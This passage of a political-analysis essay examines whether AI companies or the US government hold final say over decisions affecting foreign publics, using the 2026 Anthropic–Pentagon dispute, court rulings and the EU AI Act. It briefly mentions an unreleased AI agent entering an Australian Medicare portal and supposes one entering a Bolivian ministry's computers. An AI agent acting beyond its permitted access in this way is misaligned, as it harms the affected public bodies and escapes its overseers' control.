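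The foreigners in these cases mostly live in rich countries with governments that American officials and journalists pay attention to. Albanese could tell Altman directly of his "extreme concern", and Virkkunen could raise a cut-off in Washington. No such case is public, so this is a guess, but if an agent had entered a Bolivian ministry's website, the ministry might have missed the e-mail and would have had less hope of bringing an executive to La Paz.

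The cases also don't show how the decisions affected anyone's safety. Nobody knows how many attacks Project Glasswing prevented, or whether wider access would have helped defenders more than attackers. The companies might have made the same choices if they had asked foreign publics first. Anthropic widened access in June after weeks of working with the US government, so an outsider cannot tell how much of that choice was the company's and how much was the government's.

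## Whether the company or its home state has the final say

When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off its foreign users, Anthropic obeyed. If Washington can do that, perhaps Anthropic doesn't rule anyone abroad. People who ask which company governs them could be mistaking the company that enforces a decision for the government that made it.

The United States has final legal authority over a company in San Francisco, and an American state granted the company its charter. These facts don't show whether the government uses its authority, or whose purposes the company serves when the government doesn't intervene.

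### Rival, servant or both

Some scholars see technology companies as rivals to the state. In her introduction to the forum by Atal and colleagues, Maha Rafi Atal describes founders who want a "network state", a private community that existing countries would recognise diplomatically. She also reports that Facebook pays part of the cost of policing the American city of Menlo Park, under a deal that requires the police to seek the company's permission for some decisions elsewhere in the city. Sarah Logan adds that a company can threaten to leave a country, as American platforms did over Australia's media law. But the founders also rely on governments. Atal reports that technology oligarchs gave nearly $400 million to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, and they would have less reason to spend so much on who runs the state if they could do without it.

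Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, in the same forum, argue that the companies serve the state. They are responding to an older theory that globalisation had produced a class of owners and managers with no attachment to any country. They say the rivalry between the United States and China has made companies depend on governments again for subsidies, contracts and access to markets. Apple tried to stay neutral by moving some suppliers to India and Vietnam, but the Trump administration rebuked it for not moving them to the United States. Intel accepted American subsidies to build factories at home. In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman launched Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan, at the White House. Taggart and Schindler describe it as a way to offer AI to America's allies. If they are right, a company that refuses to serve a hospital in Kenya may be carrying out American policy.

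Taggart and Schindler's examples show companies moving towards the government because it pays them or can punish them. The companies depend on the government, but that doesn't make them part of it, just as bidding for public contracts doesn't make a builder a civil servant. Taggart and Schindler also quote Jamie Merchant's view that a new group of technology billionaires is seizing government power from an older elite, which would mean the state serves the billionaires.

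Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argue that power moves both ways. By power, they mean a state's or a company's ability to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. They distinguish four modes and give a case of each:

- A company can weaken a state. Russian operatives used Meta's platforms to interfere in the American presidential election of 2016.
- A state can weaken a company. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms explain why they remove posts and submit to outside audits, and the EU can fine those that don't.
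- A company can strengthen a state. The Chinese company DeepSeek censors its models' answers about the Tiananmen Square protests, and hundreds of products and government services in China use the models.
- A state can strengthen a company. Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI safety and promoted Stargate.

The Meta case fits poorly because Russia interfered, using Meta's platform. Singh and Reuel concede that they can't tell whether Meta meant to undermine anyone. They also have no way to measure power, so their four modes can't show which side is stronger. Two parties can influence each other even when one of them usually has the final say. A better test is a dispute in which a company and its home state want incompatible things and neither gives way.

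### "All lawful uses"

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had such a dispute in 2026. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute arose. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its own new platform, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

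Amodei gave practical reasons for keeping them. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with killing, and existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI would make possible. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, objected to a supplier deciding such things at all. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

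Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of work with the government and anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing defence supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

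Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

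Neither side was arguing on behalf of foreign publics. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected Americans, and its policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The limit on weapons would have helped people abroad more, since they are more likely to be the targets of American weapons. But Anthropic defended it partly by saying that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, and that reason would weaken as the model improved.

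### Two courts, two answers

On 3 March Hegseth signed a formal determination, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that the government issued two designations under two statutes. The company challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

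The court in California temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. The statute in her case concerned sabotage by an adversary, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also found that the two limits were only contract terms. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude, Anthropic had no access to the model and couldn't enforce the limits. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

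In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges were reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI during an active conflict in order to spare one private company a financial loss. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

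The statute in Washington was broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

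The two statutes differ, so both rulings could be correct. But the judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin thought Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the Pentagon, while Katsas thought it could enforce them through training. They also made incompatible findings about the government's motive. Lin found that it was retaliating against criticism, while Katsas found that it was responding to the refusal of an essential contract term.

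Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company complained that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials, including the former intelligence chief Avril Haines, supported the request. They argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if every safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

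On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant a rehearing. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favor of the executive, which is a small sample. The case was still open in late November. Until the court changes the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

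### Who prevailed

Anthropic kept its two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel the company. Instead the department changed suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was nearly finished. The 180 days had already run out by then. Anthropic told the court that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions.

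According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the department accepted from one company much the same limits it had punished another for keeping. The wording may differ in ways that matter, and only the parties know how each contract settles a disagreement. Hegseth's remark about a veto suggests that he cared more about who would decide than about the two uses themselves.

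Joel Thayer defended Hegseth's side of that question in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argued that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but can't remove Anthropic's directors. However, it is a stronger argument for the Pentagon's right to buy from another supplier, which Lin had accepted, than for punishing a company that declines to sell.

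Alina Utrata gives a reason to welcome some resistance by technology companies, since employees and activists have often asked them to use their control of computer systems against states that abuse human rights. She and David Ciepley argue that whether this is good depends on how the company itself is governed. Anthropic's refusal may have protected some people from the American government, but those people could not have required the company to refuse.

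While the Pentagon was defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court, other parts of the American government still wanted the company's products. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on 1 December that government cybersecurity teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud service for the American public sector, but first had to get Anthropic's approval through its own verification programme.

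Singh and Reuel's picture of power moving both ways fits these events better than either of the simpler ones, but the two sides' power was not equal. Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, while the government could refuse to buy, tell contractors not to deal with Anthropic and, in June, tell Anthropic not to serve foreigners. On Hale's test, each side told the other what to do and what it would lose by refusing, but only the government claimed a right to be obeyed. The record so far suggests that the American government can stop a company from doing something more easily than it can make it do something it refuses to do. The Defense Production Act might have changed that, but Hegseth didn't use it.

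### A government that holds back

Washington could switch off two models in an afternoon, so it is also making a choice when it leaves other models alone. An executive order of 2 June set up government testing of advanced models, but companies can decline the tests. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

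Trump also refused to slow the industry down. That month Amodei had called for the companies to pace their development of the most capable models, and Altman had agreed. The Associated Press reported that Trump responded by vowing never to "stifle" AI, and he said the country would not be "putting on brakes". It is hard to describe the companies as pushing ahead against a cautious state when two of their heads wanted more restraint than the president did. The companies didn't need his permission to go slower, however, and OpenAI had already paused some of its own training.

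Does the American government rule people abroad through these companies if it could stop them and doesn't? A landlord may know that a tenant keeps fireworks in the cellar and have the right to evict him. If the house next door burns down, the landlord is seriously at fault, but he wasn't running the tenant's business or governing the neighbour. On this comparison, the American government would be at fault for leaving the farmer in Bolivia in danger, but it wouldn't be his ruler.

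The government is not quite like the landlord, though, because it wants the business to succeed. Singh and Reuel quote a 2025 order that makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI. The government may be more like a king who licensed privateers, private ships that raided enemy trade. He didn't choose which ships they attacked, but he wanted the result and protected the crews from punishment as pirates. One could say that he was making war through them. But a privateer's licence authorised the attacks, whereas nobody has authorised an AI company to endanger hospitals, and the harm to the farmer would be a side effect of American policy.

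The claim that Washington rules through the companies is much stronger when it gives them instructions, as it did in June about who could use Mythos 5. A bank in Frankfurt that lost access as a result had reason to complain to the White House first. But nobody in Washington is known to have decided how much danger a new model should be allowed to pose to hospitals abroad. The government left that decision to the companies' directors, so their judgment matters a great deal.

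"Final say" is therefore a slightly misleading phrase, because either the directors or the government can stop the release of a dangerous model. The farmer needs only one of them to refuse, but neither has to listen to him.

### What Brussels can do

A foreign government can sometimes stop a company as well. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Makers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model and order its maker to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn.

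The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the San Francisco company took in $40 billion a year, the limit would be $1.2 billion. The company could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, where the Commission would have to justify it to judges. The company could also leave the European market rather than comply, but it would lose its customers there.

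The Commission has taken few, if any, publicly known enforcement actions under these powers so far. They were not yet in force during June's dispute over ENISA's access to Mythos 5. Investigations take months and requests for documents needn't become public, so the Commission may still be using them. But until a company has had to pay a fine, the power to impose one is weak evidence that the Commission can control companies this rich.

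The powers have gaps even on paper:

- They apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market. An unreleased model can still do damage abroad during testing, as the agent in the Australian Medicare portal showed.
- They concern risks to the Union, so the Commission has no duty to count Bolivian hospitals when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.
- They let the Commission keep a model out of Europe but not make a company supply one. European banks that wanted Mythos Preview in April could not have used them to get it.

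European rules may still protect people elsewhere. Singh and Reuel expect companies to apply EU standards everywhere because one set of rules is simpler to follow, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. Anthropic had trouble in June telling its foreign customers from its American ones, which suggests that running different versions for different countries can be awkward. But any protection the farmer got this way would depend on what is convenient for a company and how Europeans vote.

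### A country with no market to close

Bolivia could pass an identical law, but a company would probably give up its Bolivian customers instead of complying. A ban in Bolivia would also leave the hospital in just as much danger, because criminals could still attack it with the banned model.

Even a wealthy small country may struggle to regulate technology companies. Singh and Reuel report that the technology industry accounted for 17.7 percent of Singapore's economy in 2024, and they argue that the threat of companies moving elsewhere could discourage its government from regulating firmly. Bolivia's difficulty is instead that it has nothing the companies would mind losing.

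Bolivia has other ways to act. It can prosecute the attackers, if its police can find and reach them, and make hospitals repair their software. If a company's agent entered a ministry's computers, Bolivia could charge the company under Bolivian law, though the directors would be safe as long as they stayed out of the country and the United States declined to extradite them. It could also support a lawsuit in an American court or protest through its embassy in Washington, as Hale expected governments to do.

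Governments can also ask to be partners. OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and ENISA. But a company can choose partners that have something to offer it, and a country that depends on the company's help has a reason to avoid criticising its models.

The best option for a country like Bolivia would be to act with other countries. Malta has about half a million people, far fewer than Bolivia, but the European Commission acts for its hospitals as well as Germany's because Malta belongs to the EU, which has a very large market. Latin American countries could agree on common rules for AI, and Brazil and Mexico are big enough markets to matter to companies. They would then have to build an authority with expert staff and accept its decisions. That took Europe decades, while companies release new AI models every few months.

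### Who could stop each decision

An engineer in San Francisco can refuse to work on a model, but her manager can give the job to somebody else. The company's directors or the federal government could stop the model's release, and California could make it harder. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair. The engineer can vote in federal and state elections, so two of the three bodies that could protect her are accountable to her, though only as one voter among millions.

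The European Commission could keep the model off the European market, and the German subscriber has an indirect say in the Commission because he votes for the European Parliament, which approves the commissioners. But an attacker elsewhere could still use the American version against his local hospital. The Commission could prevent that only if the prospect of losing European customers persuaded the company's directors to change the model everywhere.

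The decision that matters to the administrator in Kenya is the company's refusal to give her the defensive tool. The directors could reverse it in a day, but Washington might then object, as it did to Anthropic's expansion plan in April. She needs both the company and Washington to agree, while the farmer needs only one of them to refuse, so American caution about spreading the technology may protect him and harm her. Her own government can appeal to either but can't overrule them.

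The directors, the American government or, indirectly, the Commission could protect the farmer, but he has no vote for any of them. If his own government took up his case, its best chance would be to persuade officials in Washington, who may worry more about attacks on American hospitals that use the same software.
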